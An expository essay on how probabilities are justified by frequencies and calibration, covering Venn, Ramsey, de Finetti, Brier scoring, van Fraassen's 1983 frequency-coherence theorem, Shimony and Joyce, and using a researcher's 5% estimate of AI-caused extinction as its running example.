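# Frequency justification of probabilities and the calibration of forecasts about AI risk

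## Probability as frequency and as opinion before 1983

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely something is. Weather services, insurers and bookmakers can check their probabilities because they deal with events that happen repeatedly, such as wet days, deaths and horse races. People also put probabilities on events that can happen only once. Some researchers give a figure for the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction. Suppose one of them says 5%. Her figure is consistent with either outcome, since she thought extinction unlikely but possible, so it is unclear what could show the figure to be right or wrong.

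One old view is that a forecaster's probabilities are good if they match how often things of that kind happen. This agreement is called calibration. Of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability, 70% happen. Calibration is a natural standard for forecasts of rain, but much less obviously so for forecasts of extinction. Philosophers had been arguing since the nineteenth century about the underlying question of whether a probability is a frequency or an opinion.

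### Frequencies

Bas van Fraassen's *Calibration* (1983) starts from the distinction between probabilities that describe the world and probabilities that express an opinion. A physicist who states the probability that a radium atom will decay within a year is describing the world, and she expects counts of decaying atoms to support her claim. Someone who looks up and says it will probably rain is voicing an opinion. Van Fraassen notes that a listener can easily miss the difference. A 0.6 chance of rain announced on the radio is a meteorologist's professional opinion, although it sounds very objective, and a colleague with the same data might have given a different figure.

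The English logician John Venn identified probability with frequency. Writing about the proportion of boys and girls among births, he held that "probability is nothing but that proportion", a line that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) quotes as an early statement of the view. For a frequentist of this kind, the probability of an outcome is its base rate, the share of cases with that outcome in some class of similar cases (the reference class). The view is attractive because anyone can count cases.

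Venn's definition runs into trouble with small classes. A coin tossed only once lands heads in all of its tosses or none of them, so its probability of heads is 1 or 0, however symmetrical the coin is. Any coin tossed an odd number of times also counts as biased, because heads can't make up exactly half of the tosses. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, and the researcher's 5% is a very clear example of it.

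Hans Reichenbach and Richard von Mises, like Venn before them, turned to infinite sequences. On this version, the probability of heads is the value that the frequency would approach if the tosses went on forever. This works for the coin, but any finite run of tosses is compatible with any limit, so nobody ever observes a probability. It also gives no probability to events that happen only once. Von Mises accepted this, and held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one person. Reichenbach, as van Fraassen reports, called single-case probability a "pseudo-concept" and wanted to replace it with a statement about classes. On either view, the researcher who gives extinction a probability of 5% has said something meaningless, or else something about a class that she has not named.

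Choosing the class in which to count a frequency is difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who wants to know his probability of living to 80. He belongs to the classes of males, non-smokers, and philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname, and the proportion who reach 80 presumably differs between these classes. The reference class problem is the problem of deciding which proportion is his probability. Alan Hájek later argued that rival theories of probability face it too. Some classes also have frequencies that don't deserve to be called probabilities. In a class made up of the same man, the Eiffel Tower, Mount Everest and a sandcastle in Santa Monica, half the members are under seven feet tall, but that frequency gives no information about the man's height.

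### Opinions, and the rules they must obey

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in the following decade, instead treated a probability as a person's degree of belief, now usually called a credence. This view applies to single events without difficulty, because people can be more or less confident that a single event will happen.

Putting a number on confidence takes more work. Ramsey looked to action. In an example of his that *The Next Swan* retells, a traveller at a crossroads is unsure which road to take, and the distance he will go out of his way to ask reveals how sure he is. De Finetti used prices. A person's credence in an event is 0.05 if $5 is the price at which she would as soon buy as sell a ticket that pays $100 should the event happen. (The definition wants prizes in units of value rather than dollars, since $100 means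 more to a pauper than to a millionaire. Small sums make the difference negligible.)

The betting definition is awkward for extinction because nobody would be left to collect the winnings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man in Britain who, at the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end. The usual fix is to ask what price a person regards as fair for the bet, whether or not she would ever make it. That probably gives the 5% a meaning, but it weakens the link to observable behaviour that made the definition attractive in the first place.

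Richard Jeffrey, a follower of de Finetti, writes in *Probabilism and Induction* that a probability is an estimate of a truth value, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. An estimate need not be a possible answer. One can sensibly estimate that a stranger has 2.4 children, although 2.4 would be a ridiculous guess at the actual number. Likewise, someone who gives an event a 5% probability is estimating a truth value as 0.05, even though the actual value must be 0 or 1.

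Ramsey and de Finetti left people free to hold nearly any opinions they liked, on condition that the opinions fit together. The fitting together is a matter of a few axioms. Write P(A) for a person's credence in A. Then:

- P(A) is never below 0 or above 1. It is 0 for an impossibility and 1 for a certainty.
- P(A or B) + P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B).

If A and B cannot both happen, P(A and B) is 0, and the second rule reduces to P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). If A entails B, then P(B) equals P(A) plus the probability that B happens without A. That probability cannot be negative, so nobody may give B less credence than A. Credences that satisfy the axioms are coherent, and probabilism is the view that rational credences must be coherent.

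Textbooks often require the addition rule to hold for infinitely many exclusive events, but frequencies over an infinite run do not obey this stronger rule. *Relative Frequencies* (van Fraassen 1977) demonstrates this with a simple example. Suppose that for each day from today onward there is an event that happens only on that day. Each event has a long-run frequency of zero, so the frequencies sum to zero. But every day, one or other of the events happens, so the frequency of at least one happening is 1. For finitely many exclusive events, the frequencies do add up, as long as they exist. Nobody holds opinions about infinitely many separate questions, so the finite axioms are enough here.

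The classic argument that people's opinions should obey the rules of probability is the Dutch book argument. Suppose a woman at the races gives credence 0.2 to Abbot winning, 0.3 to Bramble winning and 0.4 to one or the other of them winning. On de Finetti's definition, her fair prices for tickets that pay $100 are $20, $30 and $40. A bookmaker sells her the Abbot and Bramble tickets for $50 in all, and buys from her, for $40, a ticket on either horse. She is now $10 down, and she stays $10 down whichever horse wins. If Abbot or Bramble wins, she collects $100 on one ticket and pays out $100 on another. If a third horse wins, none of the tickets pays. Had her third credence been 0.6, the bookmaker would have made the same trades in reverse, and she would again have lost $10.

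A Dutch book is a set of bets with a guaranteed loss, and the theorem is that anyone whose credences break the axioms is open to one. In 1955 John Kemeny proved the converse, that anyone whose credences obey the axioms is not. Without the converse the theorem would prove little, because coherent people might be open to a Dutch book too. Ramsey cared less about the lost money than about its cause, which is that the person's choices depend on how an offer is worded. The woman at the races, for example, values the same prospect at $50 when it comes as two tickets and $40 when it comes as one.

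The betting argument shows only that credences should be coherent. A researcher who assigns 5% to extinction and 95% to survival avoids a guaranteed loss to a bookmaker, but so does one who assigns 50% to each, or 99% and 1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person could be certain that a particular English sentence rules the universe and still satisfy every axiom of probability. Ordinary beliefs can also be consistent and all false, but we can judge them by whether they are true. Subjectivists like de Finetti recognize no such standard for credences, so on their view no fact about the world makes the 5% correct or incorrect.

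Ramsey, the founder of the theory of probability as opinion, used frequency to explain what makes an opinion good. He imagined a person who habitually expects yellow toadstools to be unwholesome, and asked what degree of expectation would be best for that person to have. His answer was the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

De Finetti supplied a second link between opinion and frequency, which Jeffrey calls the law of small numbers. It follows from the probability axioms alone that a person's estimate of how many propositions on a list are true must equal the sum of her probabilities for them. Someone who gives 5% to each of a hundred events must therefore expect about five of them to happen. This holds even if the events are unrelated, so in a sense opinions about single cases already imply an opinion about a frequency. But the law only requires her opinions to be consistent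 with each other, and the number of events that actually happen could be 0 or 60.

### Keynes's three questions

Venn had a simple model of how a frequentist might explain opinions about single events as opinions about frequencies. On this model, a person who says that snow is 95% likely today has sorted today into a class of days and estimated how often it snows on days in that class. In his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes asked how the person chooses the class, where she gets her estimate of the frequency, and why opinions formed this way should obey the axioms of probability. Van Fraassen thought that nobody had since put these questions better.

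Keynes had reason to take the frequency theory seriously, because he doubted that most probabilities are numbers. *Critical Notice*, Broad's (1922) review of the *Treatise*, explains that Keynes thought a probability could be measured only where the possibilities divide into equally probable alternatives, as in games of chance. Keynes thought that only the frequency theory made it plausible that every probability has a numerical value, even if practical obstacles keep people from finding it. People who assign a numerical probability to an unprecedented catastrophe disagree with Keynes on this point, usually without saying so.

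Van Fraassen was not worried about the choice of class or the source of the estimate. Venn had openly allowed for some personal choice. Henry Kyburg, the philosopher who had worked hardest on the problem, was trying to remove it with rules that would pick out the right class from a person's evidence. Van Fraassen thought this attempt might succeed but had not yet done so. He also argued that frequentists don't owe anybody a recipe, since nobody demands one from Ramsey or de Finetti for arriving at a particular bet. This seems a fair defence of frequentists against subjectivists, but it offers little help to a person who has two forecasts from different reference classes and must decide which one to act on.

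He considered the question about the axioms central, and he illustrated it with the weather in Toronto. A man wants to know whether there will be any precipitation today. He consults the almanac, finds that about one day in five has precipitation, and answers 1/5. Then he wonders whether it will snow. He looks out of the window, sees a cold, overcast December day, thinks of days like that, and answers 1/3. Since snow is precipitation, he has given a lower probability to precipitation than to something that entails it, which the axioms forbid.

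Yet he may have both frequencies right. A fifth of all Toronto days may well be wet, and a third of cold, overcast December days may well bring snow. Within any one class of days, proportions obey the axioms automatically. The wet days include the snowy ones, for example, and so must be at least as numerous. A frequentist might offer this as an answer to Keynes, but the man from Toronto took his proportions from two different classes, which is consistent with the arithmetic of proportions. If he used the class of all Toronto days for every question, he would be coherent, but he would have to say 1/5 for precipitation every day, whatever he saw from the window, and his forecasts would be useless.

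So frequentists seemed to need rules for the choice of classes after all, together with an argument that it is rational to follow those rules. (Van Fraassen's way out, in 1983, was to argue that credences which break the axioms could not come as close as one likes to matching frequencies in any possible world.)

### Scoring a run of forecasts

Meanwhile, weather forecasters had been routinely comparing probabilities with frequencies. If a meteorologist gives rain a 0.8 chance and the day stays dry, that one day does not make her forecast incorrect. But after a year of forecasts, she can check whether it rained on about 80% of the days when she said 0.8.

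The standard measure comes from Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau. Forecasters knew the formulas the Bureau used to grade them, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complains of "hedging" and "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out which forecast would earn a good grade than to work out the weather. He wanted a grade that gave forecasters no reason to announce anything except what they thought.

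Brier proposed scoring forecasters by the average squared difference between their forecasts and the outcomes, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and lower is better. Brier added the squares for rain and for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2. The usual version today counts only one of them and runs from 0 to 1. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecaster scored 0.19 on his scale. Someone who knew the total in hindsight and forecast 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42.

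To see why squaring removes the motive to hedge, take a forecaster whose real credence is q and who announces p. The score she expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She has no control over the last term, and the rest is smallest when p equals q. A score is called a proper scoring rule if a forecaster expects to do best by reporting her real credence. Many plausible-looking scores lack this property. If the Bureau averaged the absolute differences instead of their squares, a forecaster with a credence of 5% would expect a score of 0.095 for reporting 5% and 0.05 for reporting 0%, so she would do better to call an unlikely event impossible. Under Brier's rule, her expected score is 0.0475 for reporting 5% and 0.05 for reporting 0%, so she does slightly better by reporting her real credence.

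Brier also compared forecasts with frequencies directly, in a series of 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when the forecaster gave rain a probability below 20%, and only half the time when he gave it 80% or more. He could tell wetter days from drier ones, but his high probabilities were too high. The Brier score combines these two separate aspects of a forecaster's performance into one number.

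In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to take them apart. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets out the formulas. Sort the forecasts into groups by the number announced. Then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the squared gap between the number announced in a group and the frequency with which the event happened in that group, averaged over all the forecasts. Meteorologists call this term "reliability", which is confusing because a larger value means worse calibration. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, averaged in the same way. It is large when the forecaster separates the cases that happen from those that do not. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency. It depends only on the events and is greatest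 when they happen half the time.

Suppose a forecaster gives probability 0.8 to ten events, of which 7 happen, and 0.2 to ten others, of which 1 happens. Altogether, 8 of the 20 events happen, a frequency of 0.4.

| | Announced | Happened | Squared gap from announced | Squared gap from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Other ten | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The groups are of equal size, so the calibration error is 0.01 and the resolution is 0.09. Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The Brier score is therefore 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16, and averaging the twenty squared errors directly gives the same result.

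Siegert shows that the terms are also differences between scores. If every 0.8 is relabelled as 0.7 and every 0.2 as 0.1, the forecaster's score improves from 0.16 to 0.15, and the difference of 0.01 is the penalty for her poor calibration. If all twenty forecasts are instead replaced with 0.4, they are perfectly calibrated, but the score worsens to 0.24. The 0.09 between 0.15 and 0.24 is what she gained by telling the two groups apart. Zhu and Ebert conclude that a statistician can correct calibration afterwards by relabelling, but that relabelling of this kind can't improve resolution. Bröcker later proved, in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), that every proper score, not just squared error, splits in a similar way.

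The formulas also apply to a single forecast, such as the researcher's 5%. The forecast forms a group of one, whose frequency is 0 or 1 and equals the overall frequency. Resolution and uncertainty are therefore both zero, and the whole score is calibration error, which is 0.0025 if the event does not happen and 0.9025 if it does. Only a forecast of 0 or 1 can be calibrated on a group of one.

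## Van Fraassen's argument of 1983

In the early 1980s frequentists still had not answered Keynes's question of why a person's opinions about single events should obey the probability axioms. Subjectivists could answer it with the Dutch book argument. Van Fraassen saw that this argument is one instance of a more general strategy, which a frequentist could use without any bets.

### Reasonable now, vindicated later

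Van Fraassen thinks that when people say rain is likely, they are mostly expressing an attitude toward rain rather than reporting a fact about their own minds. Other people can then ask whether it is a good attitude to have. Promising is similar. Suppose a man says "I promise to give you a horse", hands over no horse, and then explains that he broke no promise and only lied when he said he was promising. Nobody would accept this excuse, since anyone who says those words in earnest has promised.

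Van Fraassen compares a credence with a decision to spend the evening at a play. Both can be evaluated before the outcome is known and again afterwards. Whether the decision is reasonable depends on what the person knows beforehand, such as the reviews she has read, the time and money she has, and what else she could do that evening. Whether it is vindicated depends on how good the performance turns out to be and on what she missed elsewhere. Reasonable decisions often turn out badly, and silly ones often turn out well. But if she can work out in advance that nothing could vindicate her decision, for example because she knows the theatre closed last week, then the decision is already unreasonable.

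The Dutch book argument has this form. A credence is treated as a betting price, and events vindicate it if the bettor does not lose money. The theorem is that vindication can be ruled out in advance for people whose credences break the axioms, and only for them. Van Fraassen writes that "this general insight and strategy are open to all contestants." The underlying principle is that a rational agent does not adopt an option that cannot achieve the best result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* calls this principle Possibility of Vindication. A frequentist can accept it and give a different account of what the best result is.

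Van Fraassen defines vindication as calibration. On the frequency view, the aim of a probability judgment is to indicate reliably how often things happen, and calibration measures this. He knew that the Brier score also rewards forecasters for probabilities close to 0 or 1. He compared these two components with the two things philosophers ask of a scientific theory, truth and informativeness, which conflict because a bolder theory is more likely to be false. Calibration corresponds to truth in this comparison, so he left the other component out of his definition, and someone who repeats the almanac's figure for rain every morning is uninformative but not mistaken.

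### The calibration lemma

Van Fraassen wanted to check that a frequentist should aim for calibration, so he went back to Venn's model, in which a forecaster sorts each day into a reference class and announces the frequency of rain in that class. He proved that a forecaster who sorts the days correctly and has the frequencies right will be perfectly calibrated. This needs a proof because two classes can have the same frequency, and calibration is measured over all the days that received the same forecast, whatever their class.

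Suppose a forecaster classes 30 out of 100 days as foggy, of which 9 are wet, and 20 as windy, of which 6 are wet. Of the other 50 days, 5 are wet. He therefore announces a probability of 0.3 on foggy days, 0.3 on windy days and 0.1 on the rest. In total, he announces 0.3 on 50 days, and 15 of those (30%) are wet.

The general proof works in the same way. Take all the classes in which the frequency of rain is r, and let them contain n₁, n₂, …, nₖ days. No day belongs to two classes, so the forecaster announces r on n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ days. The number of wet days among them is

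rn₁ + rn₂ + … + rnₖ = r(n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ),

which is a proportion r of the total.

The lemma assumes that the frequencies are correct for the days the forecaster is working. If he knows the long-run frequencies but gets an unusual year, he will be badly calibrated, which van Fraassen regards as simple bad luck.

The converse of the lemma is trivially true, because if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the days on which he announced 0.3 form a class in which it rains 30% of the time. So a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets everything right by a frequentist's standard. But his calibration is no evidence about which classes he had in mind, or whether he had any.

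The lemma also applies to each question separately, so a person can be perfectly calibrated on each and still be incoherent. Suppose the man from Toronto, who gave precipitation a probability of 1/5 and snow a probability of 1/3 on the same December day, continues like this for a year. He answers 1/5 to the question about precipitation every day, and for snow he sorts the days by month and sky. If his frequencies are right, then by the lemma both his precipitation forecasts and his snow forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Yet on every cold, overcast day in December he is more confident of snow than of precipitation. To derive the axioms from calibration, van Fraassen had to look at whether a person's credences could be calibrated on suitably chosen sets of cases, and much of the paper is about how to choose those sets.

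### Which questions to count together

The crudest way to check calibration is to collect all the statements to which a person gives probability 0.3 and see whether 30% of them are true. Van Fraassen gives an example in which this method fails, where someone answers three questions about each of 100 days.

| Question | Credence each day | Days on which it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will it rain? | 0.3 | 0 |
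| Will it rain or snow? | 0.5 | 50 |
| Will it rain, snow or hail? | 0.3 | 60 |

She has given 0.3 to 200 propositions, of which 60 are true, and 0.5 to 100 propositions, of which 50 are true. By the crude method she is perfectly calibrated. But she gives "rain, snow or hail" a lower credence than "rain or snow", which entails it. Her errors on the first and third questions have cancelled out. Van Fraassen therefore sorts propositions by what they are about (the attribute) as well as by credence. Her rain forecasts are then off by 0.3 in one direction and her forecasts of rain, snow or hail by 0.3 in the other.

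With that correction, small sets of questions become a problem. A credence of 0.3 in rain on a single day is off by at least 0.3, because the frequency can only be 0 or 1. Over ten days, a forecaster could be perfectly calibrated at 0.3 but not at 0.35, because the only possible frequencies are tenths. A credence of 1/√2 can't match the frequency in any finite set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that if vindication required an exact match, the argument would forbid every credence that is not a ratio of two whole numbers. Van Fraassen thought such a ban would be absurd.

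He solves this by requiring only an approximation that can be made as close as one likes. The credence of 1/√2 is close to 7 days in 10, closer to 71 in 100, and closer still to 707 in 1,000. He measures a person's distance from perfect calibration by the largest gap between a credence and the corresponding frequency, across all her groups of questions. An average of squared gaps, like Brier's, would also work, because the distance only needs to be able to shrink towards zero. One could instead compare credences with the limits of infinite sequences of frequencies, which can be irrational, but this would bring back the endless sequences that von Mises needed. Van Fraassen's sets of cases are always finite.

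So the person may add cases, but not just any cases she likes. Van Fraassen imagines that he has given 1/6 to rain today and 1/6 to no rain today, which is plainly irrational. He then answers 1,000 questions, each about whether a fair die will land on one, and gives 1/6 every time. About a sixth of the 1,002 propositions will be true, so the die forecasts make the whole set well calibrated despite the two bad forecasts about rain.

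Sorting by attribute deals with the die, since rolling a one and raining are different attributes, but not with the man from Toronto. On a December day he gives precipitation a probability of 1/5 and snow 1/3. He also gives precipitation 1/5 on many drier days in July, and these bring the average down to 1/5. For snow, only other December days count. He is therefore using different sets of days to support his two answers. To prevent this, the added days must resemble the original day with respect to all of the questions at once.

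Ideally the added days would be ones that the person puts in the same reference classes. But other people can't observe her classes, and she may not know them herself. Van Fraassen mentions chicken sexers, who can very reliably tell male chicks from female ones but can't explain how. He therefore defines likeness using the one thing she does express, her credences. P stands for all of her credences together. Two days are P-alike if, for every attribute, her credence that the first day has it equals her credence that the second day has it. To form a P-alike extension of a set of questions, we add new days that are P-alike to days already in the set, and ask exactly the same questions about each new day as about the day it matches.

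He can now state his two main definitions:

- A person's credences are potentially calibrated on a finite set of questions if, for any distance greater than zero, there is a P-alike extension of the set and a possible world in which they are calibrated to within that distance.
- They are frequency coherent if they are potentially calibrated on every finite set of questions about a single subject, such as one day.

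A possible world here is a consistent way of settling which of the propositions are true. The extra days, which do not have to exist, are additional subjects to which the person could extend their credences.

### Why coherent credences pass

Van Fraassen proved that a person's credences are frequency coherent if and only if, for each subject, they obey the axioms of probability. The easier direction to prove is that credences that obey the axioms are frequency coherent.

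In an example of van Fraassen's, someone gives a probability of 0.2 to its raining all day today and 0.3 to its being dry all day. She ought to give 0.5 to its doing one or the other. If she does, and she regards nine other days in the same way, all three credences can match the frequencies exactly. They match in a world where it rains all day on two of the ten days, stays dry all day on three, and the weather is mixed on the other five. The frequencies there are 0.2 for rain all day, 0.3 for dry all day and 0.5 for either.

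In general, any finite list of questions about a day divides the possibilities into boxes, with two possibilities in the same box exactly when the answers to all the questions are the same for both. The example has three boxes: rain all day, dry all day, and mixed. Every attribute on the list consists of one or more boxes. If the person is coherent, her credences for the boxes are never negative and add up to 1, and her credence in any attribute is the sum of her credences for its boxes.

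If n is large enough, we can always distribute n days among the boxes so that the proportion in each box is within 1/r of her credence for it. If there are m boxes, an attribute contains at most m of them, so its frequency differs from her credence by at most m/r. The questions fix m, but we can make r as large as we like. For example, with eight boxes, getting each proportion within 1/800 of her credence keeps the frequency of every attribute within 0.01. If one of the n days is the original day and the others are P-alike to it, we have the extension and the world that the definition requires.

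This rests on the mathematical fact, which van Fraassen calls unsurprising, that the proportions of balls in an urn can approximate any coherent assignment of probabilities to finitely many possibilities.

### Why incoherent credences fail

The other half of the theorem answers Keynes, because it rules out every set of credences that breaks an axiom.

Two of the axioms are easy to justify. An impossible proposition is not true in any world, so its frequency is always 0, and a person who gives it a credence of 0.02 is off by 0.02 however many cases she adds. A proposition that is true in every world always has a frequency of 1. Frequencies can't exceed 1, so a credence of 1.1 is off by at least 0.1.

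For the addition rule, take four questions about a day: whether it has A or B, whether it has both A and B, whether it has A, and whether it has B. Let the person's credences be a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄ in that order. If she breaks the rule, then

a₁ + a₂ = a₃ + a₄ + d,

where d is the size of the violation, positive or negative. Add as many P-alike days as you like, choose any world, and let b₁, b₂, b₃ and b₄ be the four frequencies. Whatever the world, these satisfy

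b₁ + b₂ = b₃ + b₄.

To see why, count days. A day with both A and B contributes two to the left-hand side and two to the right. A day with only one of them contributes one to each side, and a day with neither contributes nothing. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

(a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂) − (a₃ − b₃) − (a₄ − b₄) = d.

The absolute values of the four gaps between credence and frequency must therefore add up to at least |d|. The gaps can't all shrink towards zero, so her credences are not potentially calibrated.

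Van Fraassen makes a small slip here. His proof supports a minimum distance of |d|/4, but he concludes that calibration to within less than d is impossible. He has defined distance as the largest gap, and four gaps that add up to |d| might each be only |d|/4. The theorem is unaffected, since it requires only a minimum greater than zero.

In the rain example, suppose the person again gives 0.2 to rain all day and 0.3 to dry all day, but 0.6 to one or the other. A day can't be both, and she gives that a credence of 0, so d is 0.1. In any set of days, the number that are rainy throughout plus the number that are dry throughout equals the number that are one or the other. So the best she can do is spread her error of 0.1 equally over the three questions, and thirty days are enough to do that.

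| | Credence | Closest frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain all day | 0.2 (6/30) | 7/30 | 1/30 |
| Dry all day | 0.3 (9/30) | 10/30 | 1/30 |
| Either | 0.6 (18/30) | 17/30 | 1/30 |

The largest gap is 1/30, or about 0.033, which is well below 0.1. So she can get closer than the bound printed in the paper allows, but no closer than 1/30, even if she uses thirty million days.

The man from Toronto also fails, despite his perfect year. He can now add only days to which he gives both 1/5 for precipitation and 1/3 for snow. Every snowy day is also a day with precipitation, so snow can't be more frequent than precipitation. He does best if 4 days in 15 have precipitation, all of it snow, and even then he is off by 1/15 on both questions.

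Frequency coherence is defined for one subject at a time, but people make forecasts about more than one day. Van Fraassen proved that this restriction makes no difference when the subjects are unrelated. If a person is calibrated to within 0.01 on her questions about Monday, and also on her questions about Tuesday, then she is calibrated to within 0.01 on all of them together, because the frequency in a combined group lies between the lowest and highest frequencies in its parts.

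Related subjects are harder to handle, because the attributes of one can constrain those of the other. If one question is about Christmas Day and another is about Christmas morning, rain in the morning rules out a day that is dry throughout. Van Fraassen treats the two subjects as one compound subject, a pair, which can have attributes such as "wet in the second and dry in the first". He borrowed this device from the logician Alfred Tarski, who used it to define truth. The person's credences about pairs, triples and so on must then be frequency coherent too.

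### Choosing reference classes without a recipe

Van Fraassen offers no rules for choosing a reference class. In his view, rationality limits what a person may think but leaves her free within those limits: "Rationality is only bridled irrationality." Two forecasters with the same evidence can both be rational even if they choose different classes and announce different probabilities.

The theorem does reduce the number of choices. A person who has picked classes for "rain all day" and "dry all day", and arrived at probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, does not need to pick a third class for "one or the other", because it would be irrational to announce anything except 0.5, whatever class she picked. Van Fraassen advises frequentists to build the axioms into their models as a constraint on the choice of classes. He thinks they are now entitled to do so, because the justification for the axioms no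 longer depends on bets.

In an appendix he sketches how such models, which he calls frequency schemes, might work. A scheme has four ingredients: some credences the person already has, her estimates of various frequencies, a way of selecting reference classes, and a strategy for combining these into new credences. In the simplest case, Venn's model, the person is certain that today belongs to a class and announces the frequency in that class.

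Van Fraassen found this unrealistic, since people are often unsure how to classify the thing in front of them. In his second kind of scheme, the person selects several mutually exclusive classes that cover all the possibilities, and takes a weighted average:

credence that x has A = sum, over the classes B, of (credence that x is in B) × (frequency of A in B).

Suppose a forecaster is 60% confident that a storm front will arrive today. She estimates that it rains on 70% of days with a front and 20% of days without one. Her credence in rain is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is not the frequency she estimates for either kind of day.

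The third kind of scheme uses the calculated credences as inputs to further calculations. If 80% of cricket matches are cancelled on wet days and 10% on dry days, the forecaster can use her new credence in rain to calculate a credence of 0.45 that today's match will be cancelled. To avoid circularity, van Fraassen puts the attributes in an order and requires each credence to be calculated only from those that come earlier. These schemes let a frequentist describe opinions about quite complicated events, as long as the person who holds them starts with some credences and some estimates of frequencies, though van Fraassen leaves open where those come from.

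### How little the test rules out

Van Fraassen describes frequency coherence as a basic criterion of reasonableness and does not suggest that it is the only one. His definitions make it a very weak criterion, because the person's own credences determine which cases count as alike and the frequencies can be taken from any possible world.

The researcher who gives a 5% probability to extinction from AI and 95% to survival can apply the test by adding nineteen other civilizations, real or imaginary, to which she would assign the same probabilities. In some possible world, one of the twenty goes extinct and nineteen survive, so her credences match the frequencies perfectly. A colleague who gives extinction 99% also passes, because he can add ninety-nine civilizations and imagine that all but one of the hundred go extinct. Every coherent credence in an event that might or might not happen passes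 in this way, whatever the facts about actual AI systems or civilizations.

The test can still detect a mistake. If the researcher gives 5% to extinction from AI this century and 4% to extinction this century from any cause, then there is no world in which both numbers are right, or even off by less than half a percentage point. But the Dutch book argument would detect the same mistake, because the two arguments permit exactly the same credences.

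Van Fraassen's argument doesn't rely on bets, which are awkward for extinction. It requires only that there could be other cases. It also bears on a question he raises at the end of the paper, which is why the same mathematics should govern both the decay of atoms and people's opinions about horses. He answers that people aim for their opinions to match frequencies, and frequencies obey the probability axioms, so opinions that break the axioms can't match them.

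Van Fraassen did not much mind whether this makes personal probability a kind of frequency. He cared more about keeping philosophers from believing in propensities, which are supposed to be tendencies in physical things beyond how often events occur.

### Adam's version

Abner Shimony, a physicist and philosopher, had reached a similar result independently. Van Fraassen circulated a draft of his paper in September 1979, and in a note to the published version he acknowledges that Shimony had apparently stated similar theorems in a public lecture in 1978. *An Adamite Derivation of the Principles of the Calculus of Probability* (Shimony 1988) grew out of a lecture in January 1982 and describes van Fraassen's work as independent.

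Shimony asks how Adam, with little experience of the world, could have known that reasonable degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability. The Dutch book theorem is an unlikely answer. In the 1993 reprint of his essay, Shimony jokes that the theorem takes some mathematics, that there was little gambling in the Garden of Eden, and that Adam's one gamble showed no great skill at decision theory. The question is still serious, because if the axioms are part of rationality, someone who has never heard of a bookmaker should have a reason to obey them.

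Weirich's *Calibration* (2009) summarizes Shimony's argument that degrees of belief must obey the axioms. On this argument, the goal of a degree of belief is to match an estimate of an objective probability, and since such estimates obey the axioms, degrees of belief must too if they are to match them. Van Fraassen instead compared credences with the frequencies that a set of cases might have, and he had to add cases because a single case has a frequency of 0 or 1. An estimate can be 0.3 even for a single case, just as an estimate of how many children a stranger has can be 2.4. But Shimony's argument needs the premise that estimates obey the axioms. The counting of days above shows that frequencies obey them, but it is less obvious that a person's estimates of frequencies must. Suppose someone estimates the frequency of days with rain all day as 0.2, of days that are dry all day as 0.3, and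 of days that are either as 0.6. She can know that these estimates are not all correct. However, many sensible estimates can also be known to be incorrect, including that of 2.4 children, so a further reason is needed to call hers irrational.

Weirich accepts that Shimony's argument faces objections, but thinks a few revisions can overcome them and make it a good alternative to the Dutch book argument. In defending it, he considers how a rational person pursues a goal of this kind, as well as the strength of her evidence and how to measure it. Van Fraassen's definitions include none of this. A credence of 0.5 in heads passes his test equally well whether the person has watched the coin land a thousand times or has never seen it before.

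## Objections to the argument and the replies, from 1998 on

James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argued in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998) that someone who aims for calibration can have a reason to ignore her evidence. This is a stronger objection than that van Fraassen leaves evidence out. Joyce agreed with van Fraassen that credences should be coherent, and he also wanted an argument for this that doesn't rely on bets. A person who loses money to a bookmaker has made a practical mistake, but Joyce wanted to know what is wrong with incoherent credences as a description of the world.

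### Closeness to frequencies and closeness to truth

Joyce takes four propositions, of which the first two are true. Let them be forecasts of rain for four days, and suppose that three people hold these credences:

| | Mon (wet) | Tue (wet) | Wed (dry) | Thu (dry) | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
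| Third | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The second person is closer to the truth than the first on every day. But the first is perfectly calibrated, because she gave 0.5 to four days and half of them were wet, while the second has a small calibration error from his 0.1 for Wednesday.

The third person's situation is stranger. She has strong evidence for rain on Monday and Tuesday, and she now learns that exactly two of the four days will be wet, but not which two. One would expect her to lower her credences for Wednesday and Thursday to nearly zero. If all she wants is calibration, though, she should leave those alone and lower the other two to 0.5, since four credences of 0.5 are now certain to be perfectly calibrated. She would get a perfect score by throwing away what she knows about Monday and Tuesday. (Joyce credits an earlier critic of calibration, Teddy Seidenfeld, for this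 line of attack.)

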